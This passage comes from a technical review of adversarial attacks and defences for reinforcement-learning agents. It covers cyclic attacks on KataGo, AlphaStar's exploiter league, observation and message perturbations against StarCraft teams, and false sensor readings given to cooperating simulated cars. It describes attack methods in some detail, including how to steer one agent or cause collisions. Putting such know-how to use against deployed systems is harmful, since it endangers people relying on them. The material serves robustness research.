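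The transformer also had the ring weakness. The original cyclic attacker won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits, although the attacker had never trained against a transformer and is weak enough to lose to amateurs. After another 409 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at that search level, and found it the easiest of the repaired programs to attack.

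Including the original attacker's training, this attack used 467 per cent as much compute as the transformer. The new training alone used about 73 per cent as much. The result is therefore good evidence that the transformer had the weakness, but it does not show that a transformer trained as much as KataGo would be as easy to attack.

A simpler test supports the same conclusion. On an 11-by-11 board, the researchers set up a ring position that Black should win. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9 per cent. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7 per cent. With 2,048 visits, the transformer evaluated the original position correctly.

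The researchers also trained a convolutional network under similar conditions for comparison. It was highly vulnerable to the attacker trained against the transformer, so that attacker was not exploiting a weakness unique to transformers. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they grew stronger, but the convolutional network did so at a lower playing strength, which hints at a small advantage for the transformer.

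Convolution alone therefore cannot explain the weakness, but architecture may still affect how severe it is. Tseng and colleagues cite separate work in which a network combining convolution and transformer layers did better on ring positions than a similar convolutional network, but still made mistakes. A much deeper transformer might also do better, although errors on such a small board make lack of depth a less likely explanation.

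### What became more expensive

Over the nine rounds, training the victims to stop known attacks took 282 GPU-days, while training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. A developer who already has an attacker's games can therefore repair the fault they expose fairly quickly. Most of the compute goes into finding the next attack before someone else does.

The repaired networks also took more compute to attack. The original cyclic attacker took 2,223 GPU-days to train. The attackers that beat the December 2023 and May 2024 networks at high search took 4,476 and 3,671 GPU-days, including training inherited from earlier attackers, and the ninth-round attacker took 7,337. *Beyond the Board*, the team's shorter account of the work, likewise describes attacks on the repaired networks as harder to find. But earlier attackers can be reused as starting points, so someone who already has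 one needs only the extra training, which took 293 GPU-days for the large-ring attacker.

Additional search also helped the later networks more. The undefended 2022 network still lost 72 per cent of its games to the original attacker at 10 million visits. The May 2024 network lost 56 per cent to the large-ring attacker, and the final victim lost 42 per cent to the ninth-round attacker, with less than a hundredth as much search. Because the attackers differed, these figures are only a rough guide to how much each network improved.

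Tseng and colleagues also compared how much search helps against the attackers with how much it helps a program against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. The repaired networks needed more search to beat the strongest cyclic attackers than to beat such a copy. Search helped much more against the gift and atari attackers.

Pelrine's results show that the protection was uneven. He needed more than 20 attempts to copy the re-tuned cyclic attack against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but he succeeded with the large-ring attack on his third attempt, even though the same network was using 4,096 visits.

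### AlphaStar's league

Nine attackers may be too few. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks with less compute, so that a victim can train against many more of them, or making victims learn more from each one. They also see promise in training with a population of strategies. The best-known example of such training is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which Vinyals and colleagues described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019).

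AlphaStar's training included a search for weaknesses throughout self-play. The league had three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races. They trained against themselves and saved copies of other agents in the league, playing more games against the opponents that beat them most often. This kept them from spending most of their time on opponents they could already beat.

Other agents, called exploiters, looked for faults. Main exploiters trained against the main agents and did not need to play well against anyone else. League exploiters looked for strategies that worked against the league as a whole. When an exploiter succeeded or ran out of time, a copy of it joined the league permanently, so the main agents had to keep beating it. Main exploiters then restarted from a network trained on human games, and league exploiters sometimes did too.

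Tseng and colleagues trained one attacker at a time over nine rounds, each continuing from the one before. AlphaStar's exploiters trained alongside the main agents and were repeatedly reset, so they were less likely to all refine the same trick. Human games also gave them a wide range of starting strategies.

Vinyals and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what each contributes, on one map with one race. Adding exploiters improved the main agents' ratings and made the league as a whole harder to exploit. An agent trained by plain self-play was rated nearly as high as one trained on a mixture of self-play and games against difficult past opponents, but it did much worse against whichever of its own past versions was hardest for it to beat. An average rating would have hidden most of that difference.

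The full program reached grandmaster rank with all three races, above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. This is strong evidence that league training produces capable and varied play, but it does not guarantee robustness against a new attacker. The exploiters had limited training time, and the main agents were under no pressure to fix weaknesses that the exploiters did not find. The ablations compared populations of trained agents with one another, not with the best possible opponent. In the Street Fighter experiments described earlier, a new attacker still beat league-trained policies.

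Tseng and colleagues did not train a league for Go. A league could plausibly discover the ring attack without human help, since an exploiter that found it would keep winning until the main agent learned to respond. But the main agent would also have to generalize its defense from one ring to others, which the nine rounds of training failed to achieve.

### KataGo in 2026

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks that same month, but the researchers would have had to adapt their software to test them. In 2026, KataGo released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that these networks give much stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights.

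There appears to be no published test of these transformer networks against an attacker trained to beat them. The 2024 experiment is a reason not to assume that the change of architecture removed the ring weakness, but it does not show that the weakness remains, because the earlier transformer was a much smaller project and had no special training on rings. Making fewer errors in complicated fights may not protect the new networks, since the original attack worked on a program that already read most fights extremely well.

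In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, which is evidence about KataGo's strength in ordinary play. Shin lost the first game and won the second by 4.5 points. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) describes the second game as the first official win by any player against KataGo.

According to 羊城晚报, Shin chose the Flying Dagger in that game because it settles much of the board early and leaves less room for a comeback. He said afterwards that the opening had gone to plan but that at one point in the middle game he thought he would lose. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) describes the third game as a contest over territory with no fierce fighting in the middle game.

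A cyclic attack requires almost the opposite approach, because the attacker has to provoke a fight over the ring. The match therefore does not show whether KataGo still misjudges rings. Finding out would require training a new attacker against the current networks.

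## StarCraft teams with one deceived member

KataGo's attackers were opponents who made legal moves. An attacker can also harm a cooperating team by falsifying the observations of only one member. In 2020, researchers did this to a StarCraft II team that had been winning about 99 per cent of its battles, and the team lost every one. Later attacks need less knowledge of the team. Newer training methods resist the attacks they were tested on, but none comes with a guarantee for the team that actually plays.

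### Small battles with a shared reward

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of short battles from StarCraft II. Each unit on a SMAC team has its own agent, whereas AlphaStar played the whole game as a single player. Each agent observes information such as the distance and health of allies and enemies, but only those within its unit's sight range, and decides where to move or whom to attack. All the agents receive the same reward, which grows with damage, kills and victory. A clean win earns 20 points, and a losing team can still score well above zero.

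The enemy units follow StarCraft's built-in program. In *StarCraft+*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that researchers still use SMAC widely, but object that this fixed opponent gives the tests little variety.

Ellis, Moalla and colleagues (2022) found that a policy given only the current time step could win a fair share of games in many SMAC scenarios. False observations of the battle can't deceive such a policy, so a team may look robust in SMAC partly because it has memorised a routine.

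### How QMIX values a team

Most of the StarCraft experiments below attack teams trained with QMIX, a method from 2018. Each agent has a network that estimates a value $Q_i$ for every available action, based on what its unit has observed, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. During training, a second network, the mixing network, combines the values of the chosen actions into an estimate of the team's return:

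$$Q_{tot} = f(Q_1, \dots, Q_n;\, s), \qquad \frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \text{ for every } i.$$

The mixing weights depend on the full state $s$, so a unit's value can affect the team's value more in some states than in others. The condition on the right means that raising one unit's value never lowers the team's.

Suppose the mixing network currently computes $2Q_1 + 0.5Q_2$. For the first unit, $Q_1$ is 3 for attacking and 1 for retreating. For the second, $Q_2$ is 2 for attacking and 4 for retreating. The team does best when the first unit attacks and the second retreats, which gives $6 + 2 = 8$. Each unit finds its part of this combination by picking the action with its own highest value, so the team needs neither the mixing network nor any communication once training is over.

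*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska et al., 2020) points out that QMIX learns team values on the assumption that all agents choose their best actions. Its estimates become unreliable if any agent chooses a worse action.

### The two-stage attack of 2020

Lin and colleagues attacked a QMIX team on a map where each side has two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range. The victim was one of the team's Stalkers. The other four units kept their trained policies and received true observations.

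In the first stage, the researchers trained a network to find which of the victim's actions would most reduce the team's reward. To compare ways of choosing these actions, they first controlled the victim directly, playing 500 games with each method.

| How the victim's actions were chosen | Average team reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Its own trained policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
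| Lowest team value according to QMIX | 10.58 | 1.4% |
| Lowest value according to the victim | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Learned by the attacker | 9.39 | 0% |

In the second stage, the attacker no longer controls the victim and has to induce the target action by changing the victim's observation, a list of 96 numbers between −1 and 1. The attack computes how each number affects the value of each action. It then shifts the pair of numbers that most raises the target action's value relative to the others, and repeats. If this fails, it tries again with larger steps. The researchers also trained the first stage to avoid actions valued far below the victim's highest-valued action, since these were hard to induce.

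The complete attack lowered the team's average reward by 10.62 points, to about 9.4, and its win rate to zero. Controlling the victim directly lowered the reward by almost the same amount, 10.65 points. Under a plain gradient-sign attack, which does not aim for a particular action, the team still won 28.7 per cent of games.

The perturbations were not especially small. The changes to the 96 numbers added up to 8.33 on average, ignoring their signs. The attack changes numbers in pairs, so it can concentrate this total on a few of them instead of spreading it evenly at less than 0.09 per number. For example, shifting eight numbers by 1 each, half their full range, would use nearly all of it.

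The learned first stage also mattered less than the main result suggests. With steps fixed at 0.1, the team still won 81 to 83 per cent of games when the attack aimed for the learned actions, but only 2 per cent when it aimed for the action the victim valued least. The learned targets caused the most damage only when the attacker could make larger changes.

### Why one unit is enough

Random actions by a single unit cut the win rate from 99.8 to 3.4 per cent, so most of the damage from the learned attack came from losing a useful fighter. Under that attack, the Stalker usually walked away at the start and hid until its team was almost dead. It then approached the enemy, often backed away again, and died.

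A simple model of combat, published by Frederick Lanchester in 1916, gives an idea of how much one absence matters. Let $A$ and $B$ be the numbers of units on the two sides, and let each unit destroy enemies at a constant rate, $a$ for the first side and $b$ for the second. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -aA,$$

and the quantity $aA^2 - bB^2$ stays constant throughout the battle. The first side wins if it is positive. Four units can therefore beat five only if each is more than $25/16 \approx 1.56$ times as effective as an enemy unit. For a team of 27 that loses one member in an otherwise even battle, the figure is only about 1.08. The model leaves out range and movement, but it suggests that one missing unit should matter much less in a large team.

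The surviving teammates could in principle have adapted, but they had trained only with a Stalker that fought. Lin and colleagues also saw the deceived Stalker sometimes lure some teammates away, which would do more harm than its absence. Repeating the battles without the Stalker would show how much of the damage came from the luring.

Lin and colleagues proposed that agents could estimate one another's action values to identify a member that behaves suspiciously. They also suggested treating every agent as a possible attacker during training, so that its teammates learn to cope without it.

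### Training teams on false observations

*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that QMIX and MAPPO, a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation, were both vulnerable to false observations in SMAC, though MAPPO was somewhat less so. The paper suggests that the difference comes from the central network used in training, because both methods give the units networks of the same structure.

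Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks*, tried four defences. One trained the team on gradient-sign attacks. Another added a penalty when a permitted perturbation could change a unit's preferred action. The other two trained the team against a learned attacker. In one of these, a network output the false observations itself. In the other, a "director" network chose harmful actions for a gradient attack to induce, much like Lin and colleagues' two stages. The attacks disturbed all five units at every step, with a budget of 0.05 on the map that Lin and colleagues used.

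| Training | No attack | Gradient-sign attack | Learned attack | Director attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 100% | 5% | 90% | 2% |
| Gradient-sign attacks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Penalty | 98% | 95% | 98% | 95% |
| Learned attacker | 100% | 3% | 100% | 13% |
| Director attacker | 100% | 95% | 100% | 97% |

The entries are the team's win rates. Training against the learned attacker hardly helped, probably because that attacker was weak. It had to output a shift for every number that every unit observed, and its training was unstable. The ordinary team beat it in 90 per cent of games, so there was little to learn from it. The other defences worked well here but had side effects elsewhere. On a map with three Marines a side, for example, the team trained with the penalty won only 34 per cent of undisturbed games. The tests used the same kinds of attack and the same budgets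 as the training, so they provide little evidence of how well the defences would work against a new kind of attack.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* (2025), by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, addresses this overfitting. The attacker again has two modules and trains alongside the team. The first, the Stochastic Director, chooses how to change the units' actions. It is trained to reduce the team's expected reward, but also earns a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are. The second, a generator, produces false observations that push the units towards those actions. If the attacker always produced the same false observations, the team would learn to ignore only those, so the entropy bonus is meant to expose the team to many different ones.

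Zhou and colleagues report that their method outperformed the best earlier methods under varied perturbations in StarCraft II and simulated driving, and that it kept performance high when there was no attack. They also prove that the director converges to an optimal attacker under their model. This proof concerns the attacker used in training and does not bound how much a new attacker could reduce the trained team's performance.

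### What predicted robustness in 82,620 experiments

Li and colleagues ran 82,620 experiments on robot, drone, traffic and power-grid teams, combining 18 tasks, 34 training configurations, five random seeds and 27 test conditions. One condition had no disturbance, and the other 26 tested each of 13 disturbances in two ways. They measured robustness as the return while the disturbance continued, and resilience as the return after it stopped, starting from the bad situation it had caused.

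Twelve of the disturbances each either falsified observations or altered actions, targeted either all agents or just one, and used random noise, a gradient-style greedy attack or a learned attacker. The learned attacks on observations drew on Lin and colleagues' work. The thirteenth disturbance changed physical properties such as mass, and only the worst of its 50 variations counted.

Good teamwork in undisturbed conditions predicted robustness to mild disturbances, but this link weakened as disturbances reduced performance further. A team that wins 99 per cent of its undisturbed battles may therefore cope well with mild sensor noise and still collapse under a serious attack, as the StarCraft team did.

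Robustness also carried over poorly from one kind of disturbance to another. Scores correlated much less across the categories of observations, actions and physical changes than within them, and the same was true of attacks on one agent and attacks on all. The researchers call these categories "uncorrelated", but their statistical tests show only that the correlations were lower, not that they were zero.

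In half of the tasks, the settings used in training affected robustness more than the choice of algorithm did. MADDPG, the method of Lowe and colleagues, was more robust to altered actions, perhaps because it adds noise to actions throughout training. MAPPO and a related method, HAPPO, were more robust to false observations.

Some of these findings contradict common practice. Giving the critic a higher learning rate than the policy helped, as did using the Leaky ReLU activation function. Sharing one set of network weights among all agents often hurt, as did two standard techniques, one for estimating how much better than expected an action was and one for rescaling returns. Choosing the best settings for each task improved performance without disturbance by 53 per cent on average, robustness by 35 per cent and resilience by 60 per cent. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because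 the researchers chose the settings using the same measures they reported.

Some of the advice may not apply to StarCraft. In extra tests on simpler benchmarks, sharing weights did help in SMAC, where many units have the same job. The main experiments also left out QMIX because most tasks needed continuous actions such as motor forces.

### False messages between agents

SMAC units act on their own observations, but many teams also exchange messages. In Standen, Kim and Szabo's *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026), an attacker who knows all the networks' weights alters messages on their way to one agent. At each step, the attacker measures how strongly each incoming message influences each agent's choice, picks the most easily influenced agent and changes the messages that influence it most.

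The researchers tested this on small grid games. In the largest, up to 20 simulated vehicles cross four junctions, and each can only stop or go. When the vehicles shared their raw observations, the average number of collisions per episode rose from 0.14 to as many as 22. When they used RIAL, a method in which agents learn to communicate in a small code of their own, the average rose from 0.16 to no more than 0.67.

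The attack budget may explain some of the learned code's protection. Each RIAL message is a pair of numbers such as (1, 1) or (1, −1), so any two different messages are at least 2 apart. The attacker could shift a message by a distance of only 1, so it could distort a message but never replace it with another valid one. The experiment did not test an insider, who could send any valid message.

The effect of an attack depended heavily on its timing. Attacks timed by one method changed the victim's action every time in the large junction game, yet collisions rose only from 0.14 to 0.17, apparently because the attacks came when stopping or going made little difference. In a navigation game, some attacks even improved the team's reward, from 1.56 to about 2.0, so the team had not learned to play well. When a team is poorly trained, it is hard to interpret either a gain or a loss under attack.

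### Path-finding robots and randomised smoothing

Most of these defences are designed to make a policy withstand attacks, but do not prove that it will. Randomised smoothing can prove some robustness, although less than its name may suggest. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) combines it with adversarial training for four simulated robots that must reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid. Each robot sees a 5-by-5-cell window, encoded as 75 numbers that mark obstacles, other robots and the direction of its goal.

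Smoothing replaces a policy's decision with a vote. It makes many copies of the observation, adds independent random noise to each, runs the policy on all of them and takes the most common action. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability of the winning action and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. No perturbation shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

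can change the winner, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The guarantee holds because a short shift moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the votes stay the same. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius $R$ is about 0.13.

This guarantee covers only the smoothed policy's action for one robot at one moment, and does not show that the action is right. A robot that always waits would get the largest certificate the test allows but never reach its goal. Ahmed's results include a milder version of this problem. One training method achieved the largest average radius, 0.207, but only 57.5 per cent of its robots reached their goals when there was no attack.

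The radius is also small compared with the attack budgets. Ahmed's best method had an average radius of 0.141. An attacker who shifts all 75 numbers by the same amount stays within that radius only if each shift is below $0.141/\sqrt{75} \approx 0.016$, but the attacks used budgets of 0.20 and more.

Certifying a whole journey would be harder still. Each certificate takes more than 500 runs of the network and has up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong. Four robots that each take 64 steps need 256 certificates, so the chance of at least one error could be as high as 26 per cent unless each certificate is made stricter.

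Smoothing reduced the success rate without disturbances to about 65 per cent, so Ahmed does not deploy the smoothed policy. Instead, a training term encourages a large radius, and the robots run the ordinary policy, which has no guarantee. The main protection comes from adversarial training and can only be judged by experiment.

| Policy | No attack | Average over 21 disturbances | Worst of the 21 |
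|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% |
| Adversarial training | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% |
| Adversarial training with smoothing term | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% |

The figures are the share of robots that reached their goals. The disturbances were gradient attacks and random sensor faults at various strengths. The gradient attacks were computed from each defended policy's own weights rather than reused from earlier attacks. This is good evidence that training helped and barely reduced ordinary performance.

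But the rise from 2.5 to 77.5 per cent depends on the worst setting. In a separate test at a budget of 0.20, Ahmed ran a repeated gradient attack from five starting points and kept the worst result. The undefended robots still succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time, and the best defended ones 82.5 per cent. At 0.30, the figures were 42.5 and 75.8. It is odd that a one-step attack at 0.20 could do so much more damage than a repeated one, although changing more actions does not always do more harm. None of the 21 disturbances came from a learned attacker that plans over a whole episode, the strongest kind against the simulated walking robots.

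### What the attacker needs to know

The first stage of Lin and colleagues' attack requires a copy of the game, the team to practise against and the team's reward. The second stage requires the victim's weights. An attacker could plausibly get the weights of a published policy, but less plausibly those of a company's private one. Newer attacks remove some of these requirements.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, train networks to imitate the team from its observations and actions, then use those networks to compute perturbations. Another network uses the full state to select, at each step, which unit to deceive and which action to steer it towards. In eight environments, this did more damage than four earlier attacks in almost every comparison. But calling the attack "strict black-box" is generous, because the attacker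 can take over the units' actions during training and must be able to reach any unit's sensors during the attack, even though it disturbs only one unit at a time.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, assume much less. Their Misalign attack uses only the agents' observations. It trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of the others, then searches for small changes to the observations that make the predictions as wrong as possible. This is meant to make teammates disagree. SMAC units often win by all shooting at the weakest enemy, which fails if each unit sees a different enemy as the weakest.

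The Hadamard attack gives each agent a fixed shift at right angles to every other agent's, without using the observations. With two agents, two coordinates and a budget of 0.1, the shifts could be (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1).

| Attack | Victim's weights | Other information needed | Units disturbed at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Victim's observations; practice games with the team's reward | One, always the same |
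| Standen and colleagues | Yes | All observations and messages | One, chosen by the attacker |
| Chen and colleagues | No | Full state, observations, actions and reward; control of units during training | One, chosen by the attacker |
| Misalign | No | All observations | Usually all |
| Hadamard | No | Number of agents; size and range of observations | Usually all |

On five of six StarCraft maps, Misalign did more damage than an imitation attack at many budgets, and on two it came close to an attack with full access to the weights. Observations from as few as 1,000 time steps could be enough to train it. Hadamard was hardly better than random noise on three of the maps. However, an attacker with less knowledge has to disturb more of the team. Misalign stayed strong when it targeted at least half of the agents. These results are therefore weak evidence that an outsider could defeat a team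 by deceiving just one member.

Every attack in the table also assumes the attacker can write chosen numbers into an observation or message. Andam and colleagues say they study how to compute the perturbation, not how to deliver it. Chen and colleagues suggest sticking a patch on a camera, but a fixed patch could not apply a newly computed perturbation at every step or switch to whichever robot matters most.

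## Cooperating cars with false sensor readings

Cars that merge or cross a junction together need to know where the others are and how fast they are moving. In the StarCraft experiments, a deceived unit harmed its team mainly by leaving the fight, but a deceived car stays in traffic, where it may hit another car or force the cars behind it to brake. In simulator tests with three or four cars trained together, false readings made more cars crash or miss their goals, and defensive training prevented many of these failures. In one study, however, a new attacker trained against the finished, defended cars still raised their collision rate from 2.4 to 10.1 per cent.

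### Four cars at a merge

Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, used a modified version of Highway Environment, a simple traffic simulator. A single-lane slip road joins a single-lane main road, and four cars must pass the merging point without colliding. All four run the same policy, which sets each car's acceleration. Each car observes its own state and the position, speed and lane of up to four neighbours, ahead and behind on both roads. The researchers trained the cars with MADDPG, the method of Lowe and colleagues.

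The simulator picks one car at random and gives it a false position and speed for one randomly chosen neighbour. In some tests the size of the error is random. In others, a trained attacker chooses it within a fixed limit, using the observations of all four cars. The attacker's reward is the negative of the cars' combined reward. The errors it chose averaged 9.1 metres in position and 3.5 m/s in speed.

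The task was deliberately hard, with varied starting speeds and cars that accelerate differently. Even cars that trained and drove without false readings had a collision rate of 11.3 per cent.

To compare random sensor errors with errors chosen by an attacker, the researchers trained cars on random errors, froze the cars' policies and then trained an attacker against them. The "full defence" in the table adds a network that checks the sensor readings.

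| Cars | Errors in the test | Average reward | Collision rate | Time steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | −1.26 | 21.2% | 17.4 |
| Ordinary | Chosen | −4.91 | 18.4% | 18.5 |
| Full defence | Random | −0.14 | 12.9% | 17.5 |
| Full defence | Chosen | −5.72 | 13.3% | 18.9 |

The errors the attacker chose reduced the reward far more than random ones, but hardly changed the number of collisions. The attacker gained as much from delay as from crashes, and it often caused delay. In one episode, it made a neighbouring car appear further ahead and faster than it was, and the deceived car ran into it. In another, it made the same neighbour appear closer and slower. The deceived car braked, and then two others did. A "worst case" is therefore the worst only by the measure the attacker optimises, which here was not safety.

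### Checking readings against memory

The full defence relies on real cars moving smoothly. If a neighbour appears to jump forward by six metres between two observations, the reading is probably wrong. Shi and colleagues gave each car a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next. The network estimates the probability that each neighbour's reading is false and produces corrected values. The policy then receives the original readings, the probabilities and the corrections. The network can learn this because the simulator provides the true values during training.

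In 1,000 episodes, the network detected 9,296 of 9,708 false readings and wrongly flagged only 37 of almost 60,000 true ones. Its corrections reduced the average position error from 9.1 to 3.4 metres. It was slower to detect gradual errors. When the error in a neighbour's reported position grew by one metre at each step, the network detected the fault only at the fourth step, when the position was already four metres off. An attacker who knew about the check could therefore delay detection by starting with small errors.

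The researchers then trained cars alongside the attacker and tested the best of six training runs for each design. For the adaptive attack in the last row of the table, they froze each finished policy and trained a new attacker against it.

| Errors in the test | Ordinary network | Adjusted training, no memory | Full defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 10.1% | 2.4% |
| Random | 19.6% | 19.0% | 10.4% |
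| Attacker from the design's own training | 17.6% | 13.2% | 6.8% |
| New attacker | 21.6% | 15.2% | 10.1% |

The entries are collision rates. The full defence collides less than half as often as the ordinary network in every row except the one for random errors, where it collides slightly more than half as often. The new attacker more than quadrupled the collision rate compared with undisturbed driving, although Shi and colleagues call the damage marginal. Random errors caused just as many collisions, probably because the new attacker was again trying to cause delays as well as crashes. An attacker rewarded only for collisions might well do more damage than either.

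Choosing the best run also makes the defence look better. Against the attacker they were trained against, the fully defended cars had a collision rate of 6.8 per cent in that run, but 12.5 per cent in the researchers' main comparison, which doesn't single out the best run.

The experiment also gave a false reading to only one car at a time, so it did not test an important way for errors to spread. If a car broadcast a false position for itself, all its neighbours would receive the same error, and none could learn the truth by observing how the others reacted.

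### Noise that grows during training

Lin, Nie and Hou (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle in Noisy Highway Environments*, studied merging onto a multi-lane motorway where cars driven by learned policies share the road with human-driven ones. They first presented the work in Hanoi in December 2024. Their method, CA-MAPPO, builds on MAPPO by adding adversarial samples to the training observations and making the noise stronger as training goes on.

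The gradual increase in noise is a curriculum, like the series of harder opponents that KataGo's attackers faced. A car that has not yet learned to merge learns little from badly wrong readings, because training cannot separate failures caused by its choices from failures caused by the errors. If it first trains with nearly correct readings, it has a working policy to adapt when the noise grows.

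In tests with no disturbance and with noise attacks of various strengths, the trained cars completed more than 70 per cent of merges, with average speeds of up to 19 m/s, and did significantly better than MAPPO and another multi-agent method. This is good evidence that a noise curriculum helps, but if the success rate was only a little above 70 per cent, more than a quarter of merges were still unfinished. The figure also does not separate crashes from harmless failures to merge. Even strong random noise is not a worst-case attack, because a large random error may come when the car has plenty of room, whereas an attacker can time its errors for the moment when the car has to decide.

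### Altered camera images at a junction

In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and Aouf (2025) attacked the camera images of cars in CARLA, a simulator with realistic streets. Three cars approach a T-junction from different directions, and one goes straight while two turn left. In a harder version, at a four-way junction, seven other cars drive through under CARLA's autopilot.

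Three cars run the same learned policy, which controls steering and throttle. Each car receives a colour image of 160 by 80 pixels and five numbers, including its speed and its distance from the centre of the road. It also receives a summary of what the other two cars observe.

The attacker knows the policy's weights and changes the image but leaves the five numbers unchanged. It takes 20 gradient steps to push the policy towards full throttle and reversed steering. The stated budget is 0.1, but the formula allows each step to change a pixel by 0.1 and doesn't limit the total. This makes the budget hard to compare with those in other studies, which cap the total change.

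The defence, R-CCMARL, starts with how a car takes account of its neighbours. The value of an action depends on what every other car does, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of cars. A mean-field method replaces the separate neighbours with one average neighbour:

$$Q_i(s, a) \approx Q_i(s_i, a_i, \bar s_{-i}).$$

Here $s_i$ is car $i$'s own observation, $a_i$ is its action and $\bar s_{-i}$ summarises the observations of the others. The neighbours' actions no longer appear because all the cars share one policy, so a neighbour's observation largely determines what it will do. In practice, the network learns how to combine the observations instead of taking a plain average. The main benefit of this approach is that it can handle many cars, which a test with three cannot show. False readings can also spread through the summary, because a car whose image has been altered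 passes on information from that image.

The second part of the defence is a measure of collision risk. It assumes that two cars keep their current speed and direction, and finds the periods $I_1$ and $I_2$ during which each would be in the area where their paths cross. The risk is the length of the overlap divided by the total time covered:

$$P_{\text{risk}} = \frac{|I_1 \cap I_2|}{|I_1 \cup I_2|}.$$

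Suppose one car would be in the area from 2 to 4 seconds from now and the other from 3 to 6. They overlap for one second out of four, so the risk is 0.25. If the first car also has a risk of 0.5 with a third car, its total risk is $1 - 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.625$. This risk is an index, although Wang, Wang and Aouf call it a probability. Two cars that share the area for one second could have a risk of 0.25 or 1, depending on how long each stays there.

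A risk network learns to predict long-term safety, $h$, from this index. Training favours actions that keep $h$ high and penalises the policy for acting differently on true and altered images. It also applies a condition known as a control barrier function:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} + \omega\,(h - e) \ge 0.$$

The constant $\omega$ is positive and $e$ is the lowest acceptable level of safety. The condition allows predicted safety to fall quickly when it is far above $e$, but not to fall below $e$. Such a condition can guarantee safety if engineers know exactly how a vehicle moves and which states are safe. Here, $h$ is a learned estimate and training only penalises violations, so the trained cars have no such guarantee.

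During training, the cars act on true images, and the altered images affect only the penalties. The cars learn to react less to false pixels, but they don't practise recovering from the mistakes those pixels cause.

The researchers compared the method with ordinary MAPPO, with a version that has the risk network but no robustness constraints, and with ERNIE, an earlier robust training method.

| Junction | Training | No attack | All three cars attacked |
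|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction | MAPPO | 81% | 13% |
| T-junction | Risk network only | 97% | 52% |
| T-junction | R-CCMARL | 98% | 84% |
| Four-way, with traffic | ERNIE | 74% | 24% |
| Four-way, with traffic | R-CCMARL | 79% | 52% |

Each entry is the rate at which cars reached their goals, averaged over the three cars. R-CCMARL clearly helped, although nearly half its cars still failed under attack in heavier traffic. Each test had only 50 episodes, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. R-CCMARL also had an advantage over the other methods because it had trained on the same form of attack.

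Wang, Wang and Aouf do not report collision rates, and failures cannot be counted as collisions because a car also fails if it drifts too far from the centre of the road. Their risk scores are a poor substitute because a car that crashes early stops adding to its score. They give this as the reason ERNIE's risk under attack looks as low as R-CCMARL's.

Attacking a single car also lowered the others' success rates. When the attacker altered only the third car's images, the second MAPPO car's success rate fell from 66 to 10 per cent and the first car's from 100 to 60. With R-CCMARL, the same attack lowered the second car's rate only from 94 to 88 per cent and the first car's from 100 to 96. The reason is unclear. The second car may have acted on misleading shared information, or the third may simply have driven into it. Repeating the attack with communication switched off would help to distinguish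 between these explanations.

### A few errors at the right moment

Three further studies trained one car alone, so they are evidence about cooperating cars only by analogy. Much like the four merging cars, these cars observe their neighbours' positions and speeds, but they did not learn together with the cars around them. Cooperating cars might compensate for a partner's mistake, or they might rely on the partner so much that the mistake does more harm. Junchao Fan and Xiaolin Chang worked on all three studies, so the studies are not fully independent.

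Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, tested how few false readings it takes to cause a crash. They used the traffic simulator SUMO to train cars to turn left across traffic at a junction without lights, or to join a main road. A car observes its own speed and heading, and the distance, direction, speed and heading of the six nearest vehicles. An episode lasts at most 30 time steps, and in the main test the attacker could falsify the observation in no more than four of those steps.

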